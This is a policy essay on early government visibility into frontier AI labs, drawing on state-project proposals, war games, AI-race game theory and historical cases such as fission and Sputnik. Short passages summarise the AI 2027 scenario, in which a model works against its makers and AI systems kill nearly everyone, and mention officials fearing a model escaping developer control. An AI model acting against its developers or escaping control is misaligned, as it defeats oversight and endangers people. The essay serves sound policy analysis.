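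Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, who spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, base their argument on espionage. Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies don't, so Beijing may sometimes know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work. Progress in a private lab may therefore strengthen China's forces before it strengthens America's. They argue that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the text are blacked out. This is understandable given the subject, but outsiders cannot check how deeply foreign spies have penetrated any particular lab.

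Harris and Harris also say dozens of people in labs and government complained to them that some labs let officials hear only from policy teams and executives, who choose what to pass on. Technical staff at these labs are not allowed to raise concerns with officials themselves. Harris and Harris propose giving officials direct contact with researchers and protecting those who report problems. This would help officials learn about unreleased systems earlier, whether or not a state project followed.

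The rest of Harris and Harris's plan is far more aggressive. They argue that an American project should run offensive intelligence operations from the start and delay Chinese progress. They concede that China would see a data centre of the necessary size, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the project, but they respond that China may already be pushing about as hard as it can. If so, the project would provoke less racing than critics fear, but this is hard to reconcile with their concession that China would speed up.

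### Would Washington want to slow down?

Some analysts who studied the question in 2024 expected soft nationalization instead of a single government project. They reasoned that full ownership would be very expensive and could damage the private competition that put American companies ahead. The government could meet most of its security aims with smaller measures, such as inspectors inside labs, seats on their boards, or a rule that large training runs need approval. They expected it to add these one at a time as its worries grew. This forecast has held up quite well, and the Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way.

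The same analysts predicted that Washington would not slow frontier development unless an international agreement also bound adversaries such as China. They thought the government might restrict high-risk uses of AI that brought little advantage, but would otherwise protect the American lead. If they are right, early visibility would inform a government that could slow the labs but did not want to.

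There was good evidence for this prediction in early 2025. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation of AI. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which shows that officials will sometimes hold up an American product. But they restricted who could use a finished model and did not stop the company from building the next one, so the prediction has not been disproved so far.

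This argument assumes that officials see delay mainly as helping China. An official who thought a model might escape its developer's control would have a reason to delay it even without a treaty, since an accident with it could harm Americans whatever China did. Seeing models early is one of the few ways officials might come to believe that a model poses this risk.

Officials' beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter too. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that desperate measures to win an AGI race by 2027 are unnecessary if scientists and policymakers have more time. As with beliefs about rivals, accurate information would calm only officials who had expected AGI too soon.

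### Is a state project inevitable?

Critics of Aschenbrenner reply that armed forces depend on many technologies that governments never took over, such as electricity, steel, jet engines and computers. Private companies make most of these, and the state keeps only the last stages of weapons production secret. A rival can buy electricity and study jet engines without being able to build a stealth bomber. These critics see nuclear weapons as an exception because governments control so much of the process that makes them.

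The disagreement depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military capability. If a model needs secret data, special tools and trained operators before it is useful in war, the state can protect those and leave the model in private hands. If the model can break into a well-defended network by itself, it is much closer to a finished weapon. This second possibility has become harder to dismiss. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, and the Cairo Review argues that in doing so the company accepted the main premise behind state control.

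That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic accepted that some models need limits on who may use them, but private companies make dangerous drugs and run nuclear power stations under such limits without government ownership. Mythos does weaken the comparison with electricity, but it strengthens the case for oversight as much as the case for a takeover.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) object to a secret project even if one is possible. Martell had worked inside the Pentagon as its first chief digital and AI officer. They think secrecy and military control would make the public distrust AI, as fear of radiation and nuclear weapons turned people against nuclear power. They also think the United States might lose a contest of huge construction projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity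 generation five times as fast as the United States.

They prefer the Apollo programme, which had civilian leadership and put people on the Moon in public view. A similar AI programme would fund energy, data, safety research and uses of AI in health and education. It would also present the technology to China as a peaceful scientific effort. This would probably reduce militarization, but it might not slow capability gains, because more electricity and better data help labs train stronger models. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and a civilian AI programme could likewise move very fast.

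### Would state control make development faster?

Both sides often assume that a state project would speed up AI development. A merged project could pool the labs' computing power, researchers and trade secrets, and stop them from repeating one another's experiments. The government could also give it priority access to chips and electricity.

The state's main contribution might be priority and protection, since public money would add relatively little. Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of American output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, which is a third of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for a whole project and suggest giving private investors a share of the profits.

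There are also good reasons to expect a state-run project to cause delay. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including people in government, doubted that the state could run it well from day to day. Researchers might resign rather than move to a guarded site. Labs that now try different methods would have to agree on one, with no competitor whose results could show that they had chosen wrongly.

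Suppose a merger stops all progress for six months while staff wait for vetting and move. The combined project then works 1.5 times as fast as the leading lab did before. It would need another year to catch up with where that lab would have been without the merger, so the takeover would leave AI less advanced for the first 18 months and more advanced only after that. On these numbers, a government that took over because it thought the race would end within a year would be further behind at that point than if it had left the lab alone.

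A single project could be safer because no American competitor would overtake it during a pause. To make use of this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board with legal authority from Congress approve the training of new models. Work would stop if a model crossed a risk threshold agreed in advance, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. She also wants the project to keep the option of abandoning a fast push to AGI. Harris and Harris also want the project to have the power to stop, but they note that checks and balances take time to develop and slow progress. A government that started the project to win the race would be tempted to skip them.

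The gain also depends on whether China responds to the merger with a bigger programme of its own. The biggest danger, according to the Cairo Review, is that each country mistakes the other's partial control of AI labs for full militarization. The lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work could then shrink.

Critics may have most reason to fear the combination the Commission proposed, in which labs stay private and keep competing while the government gives them money, priority and the goal of beating a foreign rival. This avoids the disruption of a merger and does nothing to protect safety work.

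### What officials do in scenarios and war games

The best-known fictional account is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an invented American lab called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research. Early in the story, the lab briefs the government on an unreleased model, and officials are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. The president's advisers warn him against nationalizing the company, and he adds security requirements to its defence contract instead. China then steals the model, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the lab.

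Later, a leak reveals evidence that a newer model may be working against its makers. The government sets up a joint committee with the company, and the committee must decide whether to keep using the model. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes narrowly to continue because it fears losing to China, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes narrowly to slow down, and the president uses the DPA to give OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power. OpenBrain then builds a safer model and returns to the race.

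The early chapters closely follow the feared sequence, from a briefing to security rules and then to officials inside the lab. In the second ending, though, the same state control makes a pause possible. The committee has the same information in both endings, but a few members vote differently. The story illustrates how information could lead to either result, but it can't show which is more likely because its authors chose the votes.

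War games improve on this by letting other people make the choices. The largest set of games comes from Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

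Companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work, which is a reason to doubt unverified reports from real labs. Governments responded slowly, usually after something had gone wrong, which tended to increase instability. States and the public were always catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI, unless they regulated the pace or invested in anticipating what came next. These are all reasons to tell agencies about new systems early.

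Other patterns in the games support the critics. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the contest became one between national blocs. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. American companies and leaders argued about autonomous weapons but reached agreements over policy or resources. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events.

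In these games, players usually cooperated only when a government imposed it, which tended to mean nationalization in China and a partnership between the state and the companies in the United States. Even players who had agreed to slow down and work on safety found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. State control often stopped companies from racing each other, while the race between countries continued or became more dangerous.

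This is weak evidence about how real officials would act. The findings come from a specialist's interviews with three senior facilitators about what they remembered, and people remember dramatic games more easily. The frequency of most patterns is given in words such as "often" and "generally". The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so frequent racing is partly a result of the rules. Players also face no real consequences for a bad decision and have only hours to learn their roles. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching between a president of one party and a president of the other.

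The games also don't isolate the effect of early information. Organisers could test it by running one scenario many times, briefing half of the government teams when a lab first uses a powerful model internally and letting the others find out when it is released. They could then count how often each group paused development, took over a company or ordered it to go faster. If the teams briefed early took over companies more often but also paused more often, both supporters and opponents of early briefings would have been partly right.

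## What do formal models say about learning how close a rival is?

Both sides of the debate make claims about how competitors behave once they know how close their rivals are. Game theorists have studied this with simplified races in which each competitor does what is best for it, given what the others do. When no competitor would want to change its own choice alone, the set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists can work out when information makes a race safer by comparing equilibria under different assumptions about what each competitor knows. These models show what the answer depends on, but the percentages they produce are not forecasts for AI.

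### A race between skill and shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model of a race to create the first very powerful AI, and most later work starts from this model. Each of n teams gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

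A successful project is worth 1 to the team that wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ sets how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 2, the most capable team can be so far ahead that the weakest team couldn't catch it even by dropping them all. If µ is 0.5, a team with no capability could beat the most capable one by dropping enough precautions.

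Suppose neither of two teams knows even its own capability. They face the same problem, so they choose the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), or µ/(ne) with n teams. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

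If each team knows only its own capability, safety rises with capability. With two teams, the equilibrium is s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risks because it will probably lose if it is careful, while a strong team will probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The second team prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If enmity were 1, it would choose only 0.2.

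The table compares the risk of disaster under each information condition in two examples, each with two teams. In the "skill race", µ is 2 and enmity is 1. In the "shortcut race", µ and enmity are both 0.5. Each risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams could randomly receive.

| What the teams know | Skill race | Shortcut race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
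| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Some of these figures are easy to check. In the skill race with private information, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. In the shortcut race with full information, the average lead is 1/6. Dividing that lead by an enmity of 0.5 gives an average safety of 1/3, so the risk is 67%.

Full information makes the skill race more dangerous because two strong teams may discover that they are close. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader feels secure and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sees that it is ahead by only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1.

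In the shortcut race, no team is strong enough to feel secure without knowing its rival's capability. A team with a capability of 0.45 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it learns that its rival is at 0.05, it can raise its safety level to 0.8 because it leads by 0.4. Teams that learn they are close still cut their precautions, but on average the increase in safety among clear leaders outweighs those cuts.

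The gap in risk between private and full information grows as skill becomes more important. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with full information. Disaster is likely under full information whenever the two teams are close in skill, but under private information only if both happen to be weak, which becomes very rare.

Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result as showing that more information increases the danger. Their formulas give a more mixed result, as the shortcut race shows, and the general claim depends heavily on the comparison with total ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own position. In 2013 they defended that assumption as realistic because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. It fits poorly now that labs constantly test their own models. The useful comparison for labs is between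 knowing only their own position and knowing their rivals' too, and the model gives no general answer about which is more dangerous.

The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. With five teams in the skill race instead of two, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in the other two conditions.

### Luck and decisiveness

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Two teams that know they are tied therefore take no precautions. In real research, a team that is slightly behind might still win by trying the right idea first.

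*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this kind of luck to a race between two states. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)], where m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever its performance. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

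In the model, close rivals are more careful when luck plays a large part in who wins, because skipping a precaution then adds a lot of danger for a small improvement in the odds. The equations have no simple general solution when capabilities are public, but for two exactly tied states the equilibrium safety level is 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity and m is higher when luck matters less. With enmity at 0.9, tied states take full precautions if m is 2. Their safety falls to 0.37 if m is 6 and to 0.11 if m is 20.

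Public information therefore leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War cases, including the missile gap and Sputnik. In their main numerical example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it.

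The answer changes with decisiveness because the danger comes from different states in the two conditions. When information is public, the danger comes from close rivals, who respond strongly to any change in the value of a tiny advantage. When information is private, much of the danger comes from weak states gambling against a rival that is probably well ahead. A little more luck in the outcome affects these states' choices less, so they become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls.

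Their example gives only limited support to the idea that openness is dangerous. Without luck, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49.5% whether information is private or public. At these values, then, any extra danger from openness arises only in races that are quite decisive but still involve some luck. With higher µ, as in the skill race, the two risks differ even without luck.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which methods will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear or the new technology is a version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well.

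In a plain summary of the paper, they took AI labs' behaviour as evidence of low decisiveness, since top labs were publishing their results and still investing in safety. They recommended that capabilities be public knowledge, at least in the early, uncertain stages. By their own criteria, decisiveness has probably risen since then, because a small lead may compound when labs use their models to build the next ones. But a race with no clear finish line gives a lab that falls behind more chances to recover, so it would be wrong to assume that decisiveness is very high.

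The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits internal deployment better, because a lab in second place may run dangerous models too. When the loser's precautions also count, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, unless luck already makes full precautions worthwhile.

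### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, finds that the effect of a large gap depends on what the state that is behind can still do, whereas a large gap was always good in the models discussed so far. In each of many periods, two states see how much each knows about a technology and decide whether to use it now or wait. Waiting gives a state a chance to learn how to use the technology more safely, but the other state might win in the meantime.

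An example with invented numbers shows how a state that is behind might reason. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it uses its crude version now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and gambling is worth −0.64, so the state gambles. With enmity at 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and gambling is worth −0.22, so it waits.

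The most dangerous state is therefore one that is behind, is very hostile to its rival winning, and has a crude AI system that might work. If it catches up, it can often get the same performance at less risk, so the shared danger falls. If its hostility is moderate, or the crude system has no real chance of working, it holds back while it is behind, and the danger rises as it closes the gap. A government that learns it is behind might therefore take more risk or hold back.

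Stafford and colleagues also warn that making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to use it more recklessly. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states can hold back from it until one has fully mastered the technology. If the risk falls below about 17%, they use it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises. This effect could cancel part of the benefit when an agency responds to an early report by helping a lab with safety. It disappears when competitors are already using their most powerful versions, because further safety improvements then only reduce the risk.

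People in a laboratory game behaved partly in line with this model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

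This finding is less solid than the paper's title suggests. The researchers planned to test whether higher risk made people more careful and whether attitudes to risk predicted their choices, and the data supported neither idea. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The opponent's last move predicted choices much more reliably, since players often answered an unsafe choice with one of their own. Every pair could follow the race throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens when hidden positions become known. It does suggest that news about a rival's precautions may matter as much as news about its capabilities.

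### Watching a rival keep its promise

In the models with hidden capabilities, competitors choose their safety level once. Real labs can also watch each other and respond, so the models leave out one use of information: a lab is more likely to slow down if it would soon notice a rival speeding up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety. The firms can avoid this by "pacing", or advancing together at the speed of safety research.

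When the danger is low, the firms will not pace, however quickly they see each other's progress. When it is high enough, pacing can last even if progress stays hidden for a long time. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if firms quickly learn of each other's internal progress. A firm that secretly races for a period L gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for six months, a cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress. If they stay hidden for one month, it gains about two weeks.

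Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside labs, such as METR, could shorten this delay. Their result is the best formal support for early visibility among labs, but it shows only that pacing becomes possible. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so the firms would still need a way to agree to slow down.

Faster detection doesn't always help, even when firms want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which each firm can stop permanently and its rival detects this after a delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to notice and follow. If detection is faster, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first and to follow only after confirming that it has. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a modest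 improvement in detection can therefore prevent an early stop that was otherwise possible. A large enough improvement makes an early stop possible again.

### An agency that learns but does not compete

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford and their co-authors, whoever learns about a capability also chooses how much safety to give up. A security agency that receives a confidential report doesn't make that choice for either lab. If it tells no competitor and changes nothing else, each lab knows only what it knew before, so the risk stays at 33% in the skill race and 78% in the shortcut race. The dangers of public information in these models are therefore not, by themselves, an argument against confidential reporting.

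Suppose the government commands the work, so that officials set the level of safety. A government that knows little about its own labs is close to the condition in which competitors know nothing. Telling it early about unreleased systems moves it to the condition in which it knows its own capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never safer in their model. In the two examples, the risk rises from 0% to 33% and from 50% to 78%, assuming that the rival government learns about its own labs at the same time. The result does not apply if labs set the level of safety, because they already knew their own capability and informing officials does not change their choice.

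The models also leave out surprise. Competitors may be uncertain, but they know the range of possible capabilities and their beliefs are right on average, so nobody panics or believes a false rumour. Suppose enmity is 1 and a leader has a lead of 0.5 but wrongly thinks it is 0.1. It will choose a safety level of 0.1, and correcting the mistake would let it raise this to 0.5. Supporters of early visibility often have this kind of mistake in mind, so the models neither confirm nor refute their argument. The models also don't cover a government that knows about both its own labs and its rival's while the rival knows only about its own.

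Agencies may also act on what labs tell them. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to several actions an agency might take in the two races. The last row adds a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both labs, which is not in their paper.

| What the agency does | Skill race | Shortcut race |
|---|---|---|
| Tells no lab | 33% | 78% |
| Tells both labs | 42% | 67% |
| Tells both labs, and enmity halves | 23% | 42% |
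| Tells both labs, and enmity rises to 1 | 42% (already 1) | 83% |
| Tells both labs and enforces a minimum safety of 0.5 | 11% | 33% |

Changes in enmity can outweigh the effect of the information. In the skill race, telling both labs raises the risk, but if enmity halves at the same time, the risk falls below its starting point. In the shortcut race, telling both labs reduces the risk, but the reduction disappears if enmity doubles. Even if the agency tells neither lab, a rise in enmity to 1 increases the risk in the shortcut race from 78% to 83%.

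An agency could change enmity without meaning to. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity depends on how hostile competitors are and how much the loser stands to lose. If officials promised a large exclusive contract to the first lab to reach a capability, the other labs would have more to lose and enmity would rise. If officials arranged for the labs to share the benefits, enmity would fall. Enmity may also be higher between governments than between companies, because a state that loses to a rival may fear for its security, whereas a lab may lose customers. Once officials treat a commercial race as part of a national one, labs could face much stronger pressure to cut safety.

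Money has less predictable effects. With public information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the government gives it resources worth another 0.2 of capability, it can raise its safety to 0.5. If the same help goes to the second lab, perhaps because the Pentagon wants two suppliers, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Equal help for both leaves the gap and the level of safety unchanged. The 2013 model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether the money makes powerful AI arrive sooner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources for each firm always bring the expected arrival forward, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on the size of the market.

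If an agency passed on methods as well as positions in the race, or if methods leaked, a hopeless competitor could become capable enough to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that change makes the trailing state dangerous.

The minimum safety rule makes the largest difference in the table because it limits how far the second lab can threaten to cut safety. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without the rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, since at any higher level its rival could overtake it by cutting more corners. If neither lab may go below 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.7 and still win. The rule therefore raises safety by more than the minimum requires. It works only if someone can check that both labs obey, which is a strong reason for an agency to have access to internal models.

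A rule that binds only one side works much less well. If the leader must keep its safety at 0.5 or above and its rival has no minimum, the rival overtakes it by setting its own safety just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, compared with 80% without any rule, but the leader loses, which at an enmity of 1 it considers as bad as a disaster. A government that could regulate American labs but not Chinese ones would face this problem if the Chinese labs were close enough to overtake the American ones. Learning how close they were might make the government less willing to impose the rule.

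## What happened in earlier technology races when governments were informed?

Declassified records show how some governments responded to early news of dangerous technologies. Three well-known cases are the discovery of nuclear fission, the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. The important details in each case are who told the government and how early, what officials believed about their rivals, what they did next, and whether better information led them to change course.

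### Fission: a warning and a proof

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, there would be a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

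*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, describes how close Leo Szilard came to persuading physicists to delay publishing their fission results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered the idea with "Nuts!" In March 1939, experiments at Columbia showed that fission released neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact, and a mistaken press release made them think that Americans had already announced the main result. They also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released in each fission.

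That paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them told their governments. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The American government heard later, through a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard helped Albert Einstein write. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, said that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. It also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter in October. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*,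 the department's official history, writes that Roosevelt hesitated at first but agreed the next morning to support research because he could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

Roosevelt's first steps were small. He set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, with members from the Army and Navy. The government first funded the work in February 1940, with $6,000. When Szilard asked the committee in April to impose secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Few people were sure that the work was urgent. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in the summer of 1941 supported more research, but the first forecast no bomb before 1945 and the second offered no prospect of immediate applications.

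A British report changed this. In spring 1940, the British government set up the MAUD Committee to study whether a bomb was possible. The committee's draft report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, in July 1941. It estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb existing aircraft could carry could be ready in about two years. On 9 October, Bush took these findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible on research and development but not to start production. In November, an American committee broadly confirmed the British conclusions. It estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, roughly 8,000 to 17,000 times the first grant.

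The dates suggest that proof of feasibility sped up the work much more than early notice did. Roosevelt had known for 21 months that an atomic bomb might be possible when the MAUD draft arrived, but he had spent little on it. Less than three months after Bush saw the draft, Bush had the president's approval for urgent research. The approval came two months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war cannot explain it.

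The war probably explains much of the next step. By spring 1942 the project had plenty of money and a clear goal, and its leaders feared they were behind Germany. In March, Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* argues that no single decision created the project, because many small commitments had made the final approval inevitable. It lists the war and the belief "born of the MAUD report" among the reasons.

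Early notice still had an indirect effect. Scientists who warned the British government in 1939 helped start the research that led to the MAUD report two years later, and the findings of that research caused the acceleration. The Briggs committee also gave the United States people and experiments to build on. Someone who opposes early visibility could fairly say that the weapons programme began with the first small committee. But that committee was also the kind of calm response to alarming news that supporters of early visibility hope for.

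### Wrong about the Germans, right about the Americans

American leaders overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic weapon. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning, because its government never formed a coherent strategy. The Allies feared that Germany was further along until 1944, when a mission called ALSOS investigated the German work. The United States continued its own project anyway, tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August.

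Better information might have changed more if it had come sooner. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.). By 1944, however, the United States had built the factories, was close to having a weapon and was still fighting Japan. Its leaders therefore had other reasons to finish the project when the news about Germany removed the original one.

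The race may also have affected safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly blame uncertainty about German progress for the pressure to continue.

German officials may have made a similar mistake. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote after the war that news of American military funding for atomic research reached Germany almost as soon as the war began and increased official interest. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the United States had not funded a bomb before then. Heisenberg had reasons to present the German work as a response to someone else's, so his account is weak evidence. If his account is right,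 each side started partly because it overestimated the other's work.

American secrecy about fission research helped alert the Soviet Union to Western work on nuclear weapons. By mid-1940, American physicists had set up a voluntary committee that reviewed papers on fission and held back the sensitive ones. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb.

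Flyorov was right, but his letter was only one of several warnings. Internal British discussions of the MAUD report had probably already alerted Soviet intelligence, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. In February 1941, the Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov had also urged the defence commissar to start a military programme, against strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Stalin began a small programme only around the end of 1942. According to the Wilson Center, which publishes Soviet documents on the subject, the programme's scientific director was still pleading for more support in September 1944. Stalin gave the project top priority in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked.

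The Soviet case therefore fits the American one. Officials did little about a possible weapon, somewhat more when they learned that a rival was working on it, and much more when they had proof that it worked.

The American silence revealed the project's existence to one rival, but it also kept a useful method from Germany. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and they kept the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

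### Sputnik surprised the public more than the president

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared that a country able to put a satellite into orbit could soon send a nuclear warhead to the United States, and people spoke of an intelligence failure.

The US government had expected the Sputnik launch. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, write that the Eisenhower administration was fully informed of the Soviet plans and knew that a satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. The Voice of America reports that an intelligence estimate of December 1955, 22 months before the launch, predicted that the Soviets could launch a satellite by 1958. The CIA's *Sputnik* (2017) says that the launch stunned the public and the press but not the policy and intelligence communities. The agency has an interest in defending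 its record, but it made the prediction before the launch. These accounts contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write that Sputnik caught policymakers by surprise.

Eisenhower did not hurry to launch an American satellite first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Declassified Papers Show US Won Sputnik Race After All* suggests this was because his security advisers wanted scientific satellites to establish the freedom of space, so that military satellites could later pass over other countries as ships cross the high seas. Once a Soviet satellite had passed over other countries, Moscow would find it harder to object to American satellites doing the same.

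Despite his initial calm, Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An American launch attempt failed in December 1957, and the first success came in January 1958. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, lists other reactions to Sputnik and to the successful Soviet missile test of August 1957. The government supported new science and engineering studies and financial help for college students. It also started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time.

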